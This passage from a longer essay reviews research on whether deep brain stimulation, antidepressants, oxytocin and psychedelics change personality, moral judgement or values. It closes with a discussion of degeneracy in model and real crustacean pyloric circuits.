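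Mania can last much longer. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman who, three years after his operation, had become chaotic and grandiose and run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement and insight returned, but he became so disabled that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled the mania and still let him move, so he could either live in a nursing home with a clear mind or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. When the stimulation was off, his doctors judged him competent to make the choice, and in that state he chose the ward.

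The man's judgement returned once his doctors adjusted the stimulation, so the mania had not destroyed it. Doctors can't test this with a permanent lesion, because they can't adjust it. His choice is weaker evidence about his values than it might seem, because a careful person could well prefer moving about to lying in bed, even with the same consequences.

### The dispute over personality change

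Cases like this one led to a large ethics literature on whether DBS turns people into someone else. In *Deflating the deep brain stimulation causes personality changes bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) defend a review they had published two years earlier, which argued that this literature went beyond its evidence. More and more papers theorised about changes to personality, identity and autonomy, but few researchers had studied patients first-hand, and the papers kept citing the same few striking cases. Gilbert and colleagues worry that frightened patients will turn down an operation that would help them.

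Their critics made several good points. Bluhm and Cabrera replied that randomised trials are bad at detecting rare side effects, and that doctors can learn little from an incidence rate about what the change is like or how to help. Snoek and colleagues objected to lumping personality, identity, autonomy and the self together without defining them. They also argued that even a small risk of such a change matters ethically.

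Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten patients who had developed psychiatric symptoms after DBS, along with their carers. The symptoms eased when doctors adjusted the stimulation or moved the electrode. None of the ten thought they had become a different person. Some felt that DBS had brought back a younger, livelier self the disease had taken away, although some also felt that it had overridden their will. Thomson and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians, who described personality changes that mostly appeared in the first three months and passed. Kubu and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, stress that Parkinson's disease itself damages regions involved in emotion and judgement. In their own research, people attributed more personality change, and worse change, to the disease than to the electrodes.

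Much of this is compatible with Gilbert's position. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that such changes are relatively rare and that the eight first-hand studies in the original review had no control groups. The disagreement is over how much a rare effect should count. How often it happens matters a great deal to a patient deciding about surgery, but a few well-documented reversals are enough to show that a small change in one circuit can alter an adult's character.

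### What the personality scales show

Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, collected the studies that used personality measures and found very little evidence that any trait changes. Cooperativeness, probably the trait on their list closest to moral character, stayed the same in all three studies that measured it before and after surgery. But the samples were small, and most of the studies relied on patients rating themselves.

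Their review includes one randomised trial, by Boel and colleagues (2016). In that trial, extraversion, agreeableness and openness either fell slightly or didn't change, and conscientiousness and neuroticism didn't change. Every patient had DBS, because the trial compared stimulation at two sites, so it can't show how patients would have changed without DBS.

*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham et al., 2015) reports one of the clearer positive results. The study tested 40 patients before surgery and three months after. Scores fell for persistence (p = 0.006) and for self-transcendence, a scale about spirituality and feeling part of something larger (p = 0.024). Relatives reported that patients planned ahead less (p = 0.027).

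If these p-values come from ordinary paired tests on all 40 people, the two falls in the patients' own scores were between 0.2 and 0.35 SD, slightly less than the average change in psychotherapy. The researchers also compared about 17 scales, counting the relatives' ratings, so chance alone would produce roughly one result below 0.05. The fall in persistence is the hardest to dismiss as chance, but two other studies in Wilt's review found no change in persistence.

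Averages can hide opposite changes in individual patients. Ineichen and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, cite an earlier French study by Houeto and colleagues that used the Iowa Scales, a questionnaire that families of frontal-lobe patients fill in. Personality improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. However, the ratings of patients before surgery were made from memory, and a later study by the same researchers found no change in personality traits.

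Relatives and patients may also disagree about the direction of a personality change. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 people with DBS, and a close relative of each, how the patient had changed since treatment began. Twelve patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic. Patients tended to think they had become more agreeable, while relatives tended to think they had become less so.

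These counts exaggerate the change, because a patient counted as less extraverted if the eight items on that scale showed any net fall, even of one item. The study also included 15 people without electrodes who received levodopa through a pump into the gut. Most of them reported becoming less conscientious, and 11 of their 15 relatives also saw more neuroticism in them. If people without electrodes change in much the same way, the electrodes are probably not the main reason. The typical DBS patient had been on the treatment for four years, long enough for the disease to do a good deal of damage.

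Patients also usually take less dopamine medication after surgery, and the lower dose can leave them apathetic. A man who sits at home after DBS may therefore be short of dopamine. Family life changes too. A man who needed help with dressing may suddenly want to travel alone, and his wife, after ten years as his carer, may see this as selfishness.

EARLYSTIM, a trial that randomly assigned 251 patients to DBS plus drugs or drugs alone, deals with most of these problems. Lhommée and colleagues reported its behavioural results in 2018. Over two years, the DBS group reduced their dopamine drugs by 39%, while the other group increased theirs by 21%. Compulsive and overexcited behaviour became less common in the DBS group and more common in the drugs-only group. The patients knew which treatment they had, and the trial measured behaviour problems instead of traits. It also can't separate the effects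 of stimulation from those of the lower drug dose. But for the average patient, DBS seems to encourage impulsive behaviour less than the drugs it replaces.

### Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression

Some surgeons also use DBS for severe OCD, where they deliberately target circuits for emotion and reward. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) notes that a change that would be a side effect in Parkinson's disease may be part of recovery in OCD. For example, a woman who has spent 20 years checking locks will become more relaxed and spontaneous if the treatment works. *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), based on interviews with 18 OCD patients, discusses how hard it is to say what counts as a personality change when the illness has shaped someone's whole adult life.

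Brain stimulation can also change small preferences. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutchman with OCD who developed a passion for Johnny Cash after surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is only one case, and a change in musical taste is very different from a change in moral commitments. But the change was specific, depended on whether the stimulator was running, and would not have shown up on a personality questionnaire.

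Newer, adaptive devices adjust their own stimulation. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive system for Parkinson's disease that records a brain rhythm linked to stiffness and turns the stimulation up or down to match. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues had built a similar system for one woman with severe depression. When it detected a pattern of activity in her amygdala linked to her worst symptoms, it stimulated her ventral striatum for a few seconds.

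Such devices can log thousands of small changes in dose along with the brain activity around them. With frequent ratings of mood, or repeated choices between small rewards, researchers could draw a dose-response curve for one person. But the device raises the dose when symptoms are bad, so the raw log would make stimulation look harmful. To correct for this, researchers would have to vary the dose at random some of the time.

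### What switching it off can show

DBS lets researchers compare the same person under different stimulation settings on the same day, whereas after a lesion they have to compare the patient with other people or rely on a relative's memories of the patient. If a trait repeatedly changes with the current, coincidence, ageing and the progress of the disease are very poor explanations.

Pugh and colleagues explain that if stimulation changes someone's character without improving their movement, it must be acting on character directly, and if it improves movement without changing character, then feeling better isn't enough to change personality. But movement and character often change together, so it's hard to tell whether a man who becomes boisterous when the current is on is responding to the current itself or is delighted that he can walk.

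Pugh and colleagues suggest using newer electrodes to steer the current in slightly different directions. If some settings preserve the improvement in movement without the boisterousness, the current had been spreading to circuits it wasn't meant to reach. Mosley's patients, who got better after adjustments, fit that explanation. The Dutch patient with mania doesn't, or at least his doctors in 2004 had no setting that improved his movement without causing mania.

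Switching off the stimulator also doesn't fully reverse its effects. Tremor can return within minutes, but stiffness may take hours, and patients will retain anything they learned during years of stimulation. Blinding is difficult because patients can feel their symptoms come back. The "off" state isn't a neutral baseline either, because the patient has advanced Parkinson's disease and may now be taking much less medication than before surgery.

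These limits matter for the proposal in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) that doctors should use the reversibility of DBS to find out what a patient authentically wants. This would help because DBS runs continuously, whereas drugs wear off between doses and regularly let patients experience life with less medication, as Pugh and colleagues note. Patients therefore usually decide whether to continue DBS while it is affecting them. The title of Mosley's paper quotes one warning about this, "Woe betide anybody who tries to turn me down."

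Asking patients in both states would also test their values directly. A patient who makes the same choices about money, family and honesty with the stimulator on and off has probably kept his values, even if his energy or self-control has changed. If his answers differ, researchers would still have to work out whether his values had changed or only his mood and his hopes of recovery. They could ask him in each state to predict what he would say in the other. If a man who is off stimulation predicts that he will say he doesn't mind his debts when it is on, and adds that he will be wrong, he has shown that he still minds them while it is off.

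## Antidepressants, oxytocin and psychedelics

An electrode in the subthalamic nucleus affects a few millimetres of tissue, whereas a pill reaches the whole brain. Antidepressants and psychedelics mostly act on serotonin, a neuromodulator that brainstem cells release across most of the cortex, and at ordinary doses they don't kill neurons or cut connections. Researchers can also give these drugs to healthy people and randomly assign some of them a placebo, which they can't do with tumours or dementia. Drug trials should therefore be a good way to test how much chemistry alone can change personality, but many of the best-known results come from small studies, and some have shrunk or disappeared in better ones.

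### How SSRIs work

A neuron that releases serotonin takes most of it back through a protein called the serotonin transporter. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a widely used group of antidepressants, block the transporter, so the serotonin stays between the cells longer and keeps acting on its receptors.

These drugs begin to raise serotonin within hours of the first tablet, but depression usually takes weeks to lift. One likely reason is that serotonin neurons have receptors that detect the serotonin they release, and at first they respond to the extra serotonin by firing less. Over a few weeks these receptors become less sensitive and the firing recovers. A single dose may therefore affect the brain, and perhaps behaviour, quite differently from a two-month course.

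### Paroxetine and neuroticism

In *Personality change during depression treatment*, Tang and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). The placebo group's depression improved by 1.2 SD, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 SD and their extraversion barely rose. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

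Schalet, Tang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* that placebo reproduced 75% of the improvement in depression seen with paroxetine but only 23% of the fall in neuroticism. If the 0.18 SD fall on placebo is 23% of the fall on paroxetine, neuroticism fell by roughly 0.8 SD on the drug, about twice the average change in the 2017 review of treatment studies. Even so, Brent Roberts, who led that review, told Medical Xpress (2017), "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert."

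As with psychotherapy, the treatment might only have lifted patients' mood, which Tang and colleagues call the state effect hypothesis. When they adjusted for improvement in depression, paroxetine still changed both traits more than placebo did. However, as many as 11 of the 17 items on their depression scale are about bodily symptoms such as insomnia, which the neuroticism questionnaire leaves out. Adjusting for the total score might therefore not fully account for improved mood.

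Schalet and colleagues dealt with this by reanalysing the 131 patients on paroxetine or placebo who had complete symptom scores, and adjusting only for psychological symptoms. Paroxetine still reduced neuroticism by 0.53 SD more than placebo. In the same patients, psychological symptoms of depression fell by 19 points out of 100 on placebo and 29 on paroxetine. Neuroticism fell less than a quarter as much on placebo as on paroxetine, whereas it should have fallen about two-thirds as much if it simply followed mood.

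This is good but not conclusive evidence against the simplest version of the state effect hypothesis. Adjusting for a noisy measure of mood removes only some of mood's influence. Some patients may have recognised paroxetine from its side effects and expected to change. Patients on paroxetine whose neuroticism fell further were less likely to relapse, which could mean that the drug had made them less vulnerable or just that they had recovered more fully. Because the patients were still taking the drug when they filled in the questionnaires, the trial can't show whether the change would last after they stopped taking it.

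### SSRIs in people who aren't depressed

Healthy volunteers have no depression to relieve, so they offer a cleaner test of whether an antidepressant itself changes personality. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy people either the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks. All had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. On one questionnaire, neuroticism fell by 3.0 points in the escitalopram group and rose by 1.0 in the placebo group, a difference of about 0.2 SD that could easily be chance. On another questionnaire, neuroticism fell slightly more in the placebo group.

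The published figures for the first questionnaire are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 0.4 SD, so an effect as large as paroxetine's in depressed patients looks unlikely. A modest effect is possible, especially as the dose was fairly low and several people had little of the drug in their blood. Healthy people also start with lower neuroticism, which leaves less room for it to fall. Agreeableness rose on escitalopram relative to placebo, but the result was no longer significant after correction for the number of traits tested. Knorr and colleagues also cite a trial in which 26 healthy people on paroxetine reported less negative emotion and behaved more sociably than 25 on placebo.

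A lower neuroticism score may reflect blunted emotions rather than greater calm. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* describes a trial in which 66 people took escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. Those on escitalopram were less sensitive to reinforcement, meaning that the outcomes of their choices had less influence on what they chose next. This may be related to the emotional blunting that many patients describe. In a 2017 survey by Guy Goodwin and colleagues, 46% of 669 people taking antidepressants reported some blunting, although depression can cause it too. If a father stops worrying about his daughter's exams, he may have become calmer or he may care slightly less how she does, and his score on a neuroticism scale would be the same either way.

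### Citalopram and harm to others

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues tested more directly whether serotonin affects moral choices. They gave healthy volunteers the SSRI citalopram and compared its effects with those of a placebo and of a drug that acts on a different neuromodulator. On citalopram, people were more likely to say it was wrong to kill one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also turned down fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a refusal costs the other player money. Patients with vmPFC damage differ from healthy people in the opposite direction on both tests. But the study had only 24 participants, according to NEJM Clinician, and the dilemmas were hypothetical.

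In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) first set an electric shock to a level that each participant considered mildly painful. Participants then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the participant, but the shocks were sometimes for the participant and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

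They described each person's choices with a simple model. If we leave out its term for loss aversion, the value of accepting £m for s extra shocks is (1 − κ)m − κs, where κ is the weight the person gives to harm. Someone with a κ of zero will accept any number of shocks for a penny. The person is indifferent when m/s = κ/(1 − κ), which is their price in pounds for one shock. A price of 44p corresponds to a κ of about 0.31, and 73p to about 0.42.

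In the first experiment, 89 people took a single dose of citalopram or a placebo. The average price of a shock to oneself was 35p on placebo and 60p on citalopram, and the average price of a shock to the stranger was 44p and 73p. Judging from the reported test statistics, the drug increased κ by about 0.6 SD for oneself and 0.5 SD for the stranger. The drug didn't change how much the shocks hurt, and changes in mood didn't explain the result.

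Citalopram probably made people more averse to harm in general, without making them put others further ahead of themselves. It made them more averse to their own pain as well as the stranger's, and with or without the drug, they paid about a quarter more to prevent a shock to the stranger than to prevent one to themselves. If caring about harm is a value, the drug seems able to change a value within hours.

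In the second experiment, 86 people took either a placebo or the Parkinson's drug levodopa. Levodopa removed most of the extra weight people normally gave to the stranger's pain, and those who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger over the whole task. This is closer to a change in selfishness, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.04), and levodopa had no clear effect on how people valued either kind of shock separately.

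*Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* reports a preregistered study in which 41 people took citalopram or a placebo before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The citalopram group cooperated an estimated 20% more (confidence interval 2% to 37%). This is consistent with Crockett's work, but it doesn't replicate the shock experiment, and none of these single-dose studies shows that people become kinder after months on an SSRI, when the drug may be dulling their response to consequences.

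### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin research shows that a small experiment can badly mislead even when it is well designed. Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding. It also acts as a signal in the brain, and in several mammal species it helps animals bond. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave male students a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo and had them play a game in which an investor with 12 units of money could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 to a stranger. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the stranger decided how much to return, if any.

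Investors given oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, compared with 8.1 in the placebo group, and 45% sent everything, compared with 21%. When a random process replaced the stranger, oxytocin made no difference, so it didn't seem to make people more willing to take risks in general. It also didn't make the strangers return more money.

Each group had only 29 investors. The difference was about 0.5 SD and was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase (p = 0.029). A standard two-sided test would have given about 0.058. With groups this small, a difference has to be about 0.5 SD to pass a two-sided test. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, any study of this size that found a significant increase in trust would overstate the effect at least fivefold, and studies that found nothing would be less likely to be published.

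By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate the result, according to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 study, then worked with other researchers on a much larger test of 677 men, and they registered their hypothesis in advance. *Oxytocin and Trust*, by Declerck, Boone and colleagues, reported the results in 2020. Some of the men met in small groups before the game, much as in 2005, and others never saw each other. Oxytocin did not increase trust among the men who had met. Among those who hadn't, it seemed to make generally distrustful men more trusting, but the researchers hadn't predicted this and advised caution.

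Kroll et al. ran another registered replication, with 211 people. They combined their data with Declerck's, for a total of 532 people, and concluded that any effect was too small for most laboratories to study. They also found no sign that it depended on how trusting people already were.

The latest trial's result contradicts that last point. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (2025, published in a journal in August 2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested the unexpected result from 2020. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports that 359 distrustful men played the game anonymously, and those who had taken oxytocin sent about 15% more money than those on placebo. Because the trial recruited only distrustful men, it was better able to detect an effect in them than Kroll's was. But the most distrustful men in this group didn't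 respond more than the others, which is odd if oxytocin's effect depends on distrust. The team also included researchers from the earlier studies, so an independent replication would help.

On current evidence, oxytocin probably has little or no effect on trust in men generally, and perhaps a modest effect in distrustful men who play a trust game anonymously. Crockett's shock experiments had about 45 people per group and found effects about as large as Kosfeld's, so we should be nearly as cautious about their results until someone repeats the experiments on a larger scale.

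### Psychedelics and openness

The body converts psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms, into psilocin. Psilocin and LSD are similar enough to serotonin to activate the serotonin 2A receptor, which is common on large excitatory neurons in the cortex. Activating it makes these neurons easier to excite and disrupts the coordination of activity between brain regions. If volunteers first take ketanserin, a drug that blocks the receptor, psilocybin has very little effect on their perception. An SSRI, by contrast, prolongs the brain's own serotonin signals at many kinds of receptor.

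A psychedelic wears off within hours, so any lasting change in personality must come from an effect that outlasts the drug. This could be new connections between neurons, since a single dose makes neurons in the frontal cortex of mice grow extra contact points, some of which last at least a month. It could also be something the person learned or felt during the experience, as with any memorable event.

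In 2011, Katherine MacLean and colleagues pooled two trials of psilocybin in 52 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that openness to experience was higher both one to two months and 14 months afterwards. *MDLSD*, the protocol for a later LSD trial, notes that the lasting increase occurred in people who had a mystical experience during a session. The increase is striking because adults' openness usually changes very slowly.

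But researchers can't randomly assign people to have a mystical experience, so those who have one may have been more ready to change from the start. Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, point out that one of the best predictors of such an experience is absorption, a tendency to become immersed in one's imagination or surroundings.

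Later results were mixed. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* notes that one of the two original trials, on its own, had found no significant change in openness. The same research group's later placebo-controlled trial found no increase in openness after a month, only an increase in conscientiousness. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, patients with treatment-resistant depression became more open, more extraverted and less neurotic three months after taking psilocybin. But that study had no control group, and the patients' depression had also improved.

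### Psilocybin against escitalopram

Weiss and colleagues analysed a trial that randomly assigned 59 people with depression to psilocybin or escitalopram. The psilocybin group took two 25 mg doses three weeks apart, plus daily placebo capsules. The escitalopram group took that drug daily for six weeks, plus two 1 mg doses of psilocybin, too little to cause a full psychedelic experience. Both groups received the same psychological support.

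After six weeks, neuroticism had fallen by an estimated 0.63 in the psilocybin group and 0.38 in the escitalopram group. These are regression coefficients, so they are not directly comparable with the SDs given for paroxetine. Openness rose by 0.23 with psilocybin and 0.28 with escitalopram, so psilocybin had no advantage on the trait it was known for raising. Both groups also became more agreeable, more conscientious and less impulsive. None of the differences between the groups was significant, although the researchers thought psilocybin might have had a distinctive effect on absorption.

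*Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, a 2026 review, describes the changes as broader with psilocybin. More traits did change significantly in that group. But a trait can change significantly in one group and just miss significance in the other even when the two changes are nearly the same size, so the direct comparison matters more. With about 30 people per group, a trial would fail to detect a true difference of 0.5 SD about half the time. The two treatments may differ moderately, but this trial provides little evidence that they do.

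Without an untreated group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from either drug. The therapy sessions, patients' expectations and natural recovery could all have contributed. Weiss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 81 studies of psychiatric drugs, which found a large fall in neuroticism, small improvements in extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and no reliable change in openness. Except in openness, the psilocybin group changed in much the same way.

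### Failed blinding, expectancy and self-selection

In a blinded trial, participants aren't supposed to know whether they took the drug or a placebo, but it is hard to take a full dose of psilocybin without noticing. In a 2022 trial of psilocybin for alcohol dependence, led by Michael Bogenschutz, about 94% of participants correctly guessed what they had taken, even though the control drug also had noticeable effects.

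To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose psilocybin has no effect on openness, but people who believe they have taken it rate themselves 0.4 SD more open. If 94% of each group guess correctly whether they took it, the psilocybin group will score higher by 0.4 × (0.94 − 0.06), or 0.35 SD. If only 60% guess correctly, the false effect shrinks to 0.08 SD.

Belief alone seems to be powerful. In 2021, Balázs Szigeti and colleagues published a study of 191 people who already planned to take microdoses, amounts of a psychedelic too small to cause hallucinations. The participants prepared their own capsules, leaving some empty, and mixed them up so that they didn't know which they were taking. After four weeks, those on microdoses had improved on a range of psychological measures, but those on placebo had improved about as much.

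Weiss and colleagues asked their patients before treatment how much they expected each drug to help. Patients who expected more from escitalopram changed more on it, but expectations of psilocybin didn't predict how much patients changed on it. This is some evidence against the idea that psilocybin works only through expectation. However, nearly everyone who joins a psilocybin trial may expect it to help a lot, which would leave too little variation to find a link. Asking beforehand also can't measure how disappointed patients feel when they realise they got the other drug.

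Self-selection makes studies outside the laboratory even harder to interpret. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* cites a ten-year follow-up of 247 people who had taken LSD, in which only the 23% who took it again showed positive personality changes. The LSD may have changed them, or people who were already changing may have wanted more of it. A controlled study of 16 healthy people found no change after a year.

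Informants could help, particularly if they don't know what the person took. Weiss and colleagues mention research in which people who attended psychedelic ceremonies reported becoming much more extraverted, but the people who knew them didn't see the change.

### Metaphysical, moral and political beliefs

Personality scales don't measure beliefs about what exists and what matters, which psychedelic users often say have changed. In 2021, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues published a survey in which people who planned to take a psychedelic answered questions before and after doing so. On average, they moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. Most of the changes were still present six months later. Data from the trial of psilocybin and escitalopram showed a similar shift. Because that trial assigned treatments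 at random, self-selection is less of a concern, but participants could probably still guess which drug they had received.

The size of any such change is uncertain. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues followed people before and after they took psilocybin in everyday settings. They reported in 2024 that participants became more willing to attribute minds to other living and non-living things, but that their broader metaphysical beliefs changed little and most atheists remained atheists.

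There is less evidence on politics and morality. Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported in 2018 that patients became less authoritarian after psilocybin, but they compared only seven treated patients with seven controls and didn't assign them at random. Some far-right extremists also use psychedelics, so the drugs don't push everyone towards liberal politics. In 2017, Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 32 healthy people psilocybin and a placebo on different days. Psilocybin made them respond more emotionally to the feelings of people in pictures, but it didn't change their answers to moral dilemmas.

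A new belief can also change someone's behaviour without changing their values. A woman who comes to believe that trees are conscious may stop cutting them down because she has always cared about conscious beings. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask what she would do if trees turned out not to be conscious.

### Temporary, lasting and rare changes

The experiments on citalopram, levodopa and oxytocin tested people within hours of a single dose. They show that a drug may influence a decision while it is active, but not that it changes anyone's values afterwards.

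The psilocybin trial offers some of the better evidence on lasting average changes, because patients filled in the questionnaires again six months after the main trial ended. Neuroticism was still lower by about the same amount in both groups (0.47 after psilocybin and 0.46 after escitalopram), while agreeableness was still higher only in the psilocybin group. But 13 of the 59 patients didn't respond to the follow-up, and depression often improves with time anyway. A lasting fall in neuroticism after treatment is plausible, but nobody has shown that psilocybin changes personality more than ordinary treatment does.

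Averages barely reflect the rare people who change drastically. If one person in 200 shifts by 3 SD and the rest don't change, the mean moves by only 0.015 SD. The most serious of these drastic changes are persistent psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, and mania.

In 1960, Sidney Cohen surveyed researchers who had given LSD or mescaline to about 5,000 people. Psychotic reactions that lasted more than two days occurred in about 0.8 per 1,000 experimental volunteers and 1.8 per 1,000 psychiatric patients. In a recent meta-analysis of newer evidence, Michel Sabé and colleagues put the rate of psychosis after psychedelics at 0.6% in randomised trials, 0.2% in uncontrolled trials and 0.002% in population studies. The rates probably differ because of both who took the drugs and how closely researchers watched them. At a rate of 0.6%, the chance of even one case in a trial that gives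 psilocybin to 30 people is only about 17%.

Modern trials usually exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis, so their rates of psychosis don't apply to everyone. In the uncontrolled trials that included people with schizophrenia, Sabé and colleagues found that 3.8% developed long-lasting psychotic symptoms. Daniel Myran and colleagues studied 5,217 people in Ontario who had gone to an emergency department because of hallucinogens. Within three years, 4% had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder, compared with 0.15% of the general population. After adjustment for other drug use and mental illness, their risk was about 3.5 times that of the general population. These people had reacted badly enough to need emergency care, and some may already have been developing schizophrenia.

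Mania can also follow antidepressant treatment. In 2015, Rashmi Patel and colleagues reported on 21,012 adults in London with depression and no previous diagnosis of bipolar disorder. About 11 in 1,000 developed mania or bipolar disorder each year, and the rate was roughly a third higher among those who had taken SSRIs. Bipolar disorder often begins with depression, so some of these patients probably already had it, undiagnosed. The study therefore can't show how many of them would have become manic without the drug.

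## Simulated nervous systems

In a computer model of a nervous system, researchers can alter a single synapse, run the model, and then restore the synapse. Antidepressants and psychedelics act on many kinds of neuron at once, so even a good trial can't show which of their effects changed a patient. Today's models reproduce only simple behaviour in simple animals, and none has a personality to measure. But researchers can use them to learn why a circuit tolerates one change and not another, which is very hard to learn from patients.

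### One rhythm from many circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons, controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two. As the inhibition wears off, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron rebounds and fires, followed by the pyloric (PY) neurons. In lobsters the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. The ganglion keeps producing this rhythm in a dish, so researchers can easily check whether the circuit still works after they change something.

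Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a model of the circuit with one neuron for each group and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, giving 150 combinations. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of electrical conductance), giving 135,000 combinations. They simulated every combination of neurons with every combination of synapses, or 20,250,000 circuits in all.

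A fifth of these circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers used recordings from 99 lobsters and required each circuit to come within two standard deviations of the lobster average on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. It is also weak in real animals, which is some evidence that the model is realistic.

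Degeneracy is the ability of differently built circuits to produce the same behaviour. To see how it works, imagine a neuron that fires properly as long as two of its currents, A and B, add up to between 8 and 25 units:

1. Neither current needs a particular value. One animal might have A = 8 and B = 2, and another A = 2 and B = 8. Both have a total of 10, so both neurons work.
2. A change in one current can make up for a change in the other. If A falls from 8 to 5 in the first animal, the total drops to 7 and the neuron fails, unless B rises as well.
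3. The size of a change therefore doesn't determine its effect. Lowering A by 3 stops the first animal's neuron, but lowering A by 6 and raising B by 6 does no harm.
4. New conditions can expose the difference between the animals. Suppose that warming the water by 10°C doubles A and triples B. The first animal now has 16 + 6 = 22 and still works, while the second has 4 + 24 = 28 and fails.

Real neurons have more currents, which don't simply add up, but the same principle applies. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* models the pyloric circuit with 31 parameters and notes that neural systems can be robust to some parameter changes and highly sensitive to others.

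A model might work with settings that no animal has. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether searching a database of models can adequately show how real circuits are built. Measurements from living animals partly address this concern. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important parameters vary two- to sixfold, so real circuits differ, though by much less than the successful models. Prinz and colleagues also acknowledged that a real circuit must work properly under various neuromodulators, which could rule out many of their 452,516 solutions.

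A connectome records synapses but not the ion channels in each neuron, so it matters whether a circuit is more sensitive to changes in its synapses or its ion channels. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) produced 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but very different settings. In each circuit, they randomly changed by up to 100% either the 27 ion channel settings or the seven synapse settings, and counted how often the rhythm persisted. Some circuits tolerated much larger changes than others, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in their ion channels.

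This may be partly because changing 27 settings at once gives more chances for something to go wrong than changing seven. But when the researchers varied two settings at a time in two of the models, the rhythm survived across 49% to 61% of the range for ion channels and 62% to 94% for synapses. The bigger uncertainty is whether the result applies to other circuits. All the synapses in the model are inhibitory, and Fournier and colleagues say that a circuit with mostly excitatory synapses might depend more on synaptic strength.

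### Alike until they fail

Temperature is a good test of these hidden differences because it affects every ion channel and synapse, but not all by the same amount. The crab *Cancer borealis* can't regulate its body temperature, which may swing by 10°C in a day. Its pyloric rhythm speeds up as the water warms, but *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012) reports that the relative timing of the neurons barely changes between 7 and 23°C.

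At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) shows a ganglion at 31°C whose pacemaker neurons had fallen silent while its PY neurons fired continuously. Its normal rhythm returned when the researchers cooled it to 11°C. Other ganglia crashed in different ways, even though they had all responded similarly to milder warming. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (Rinberg, Taylor and Marder, 2013) reports the same for pacemakers isolated from the rest of the circuit. Above 23°C, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways.

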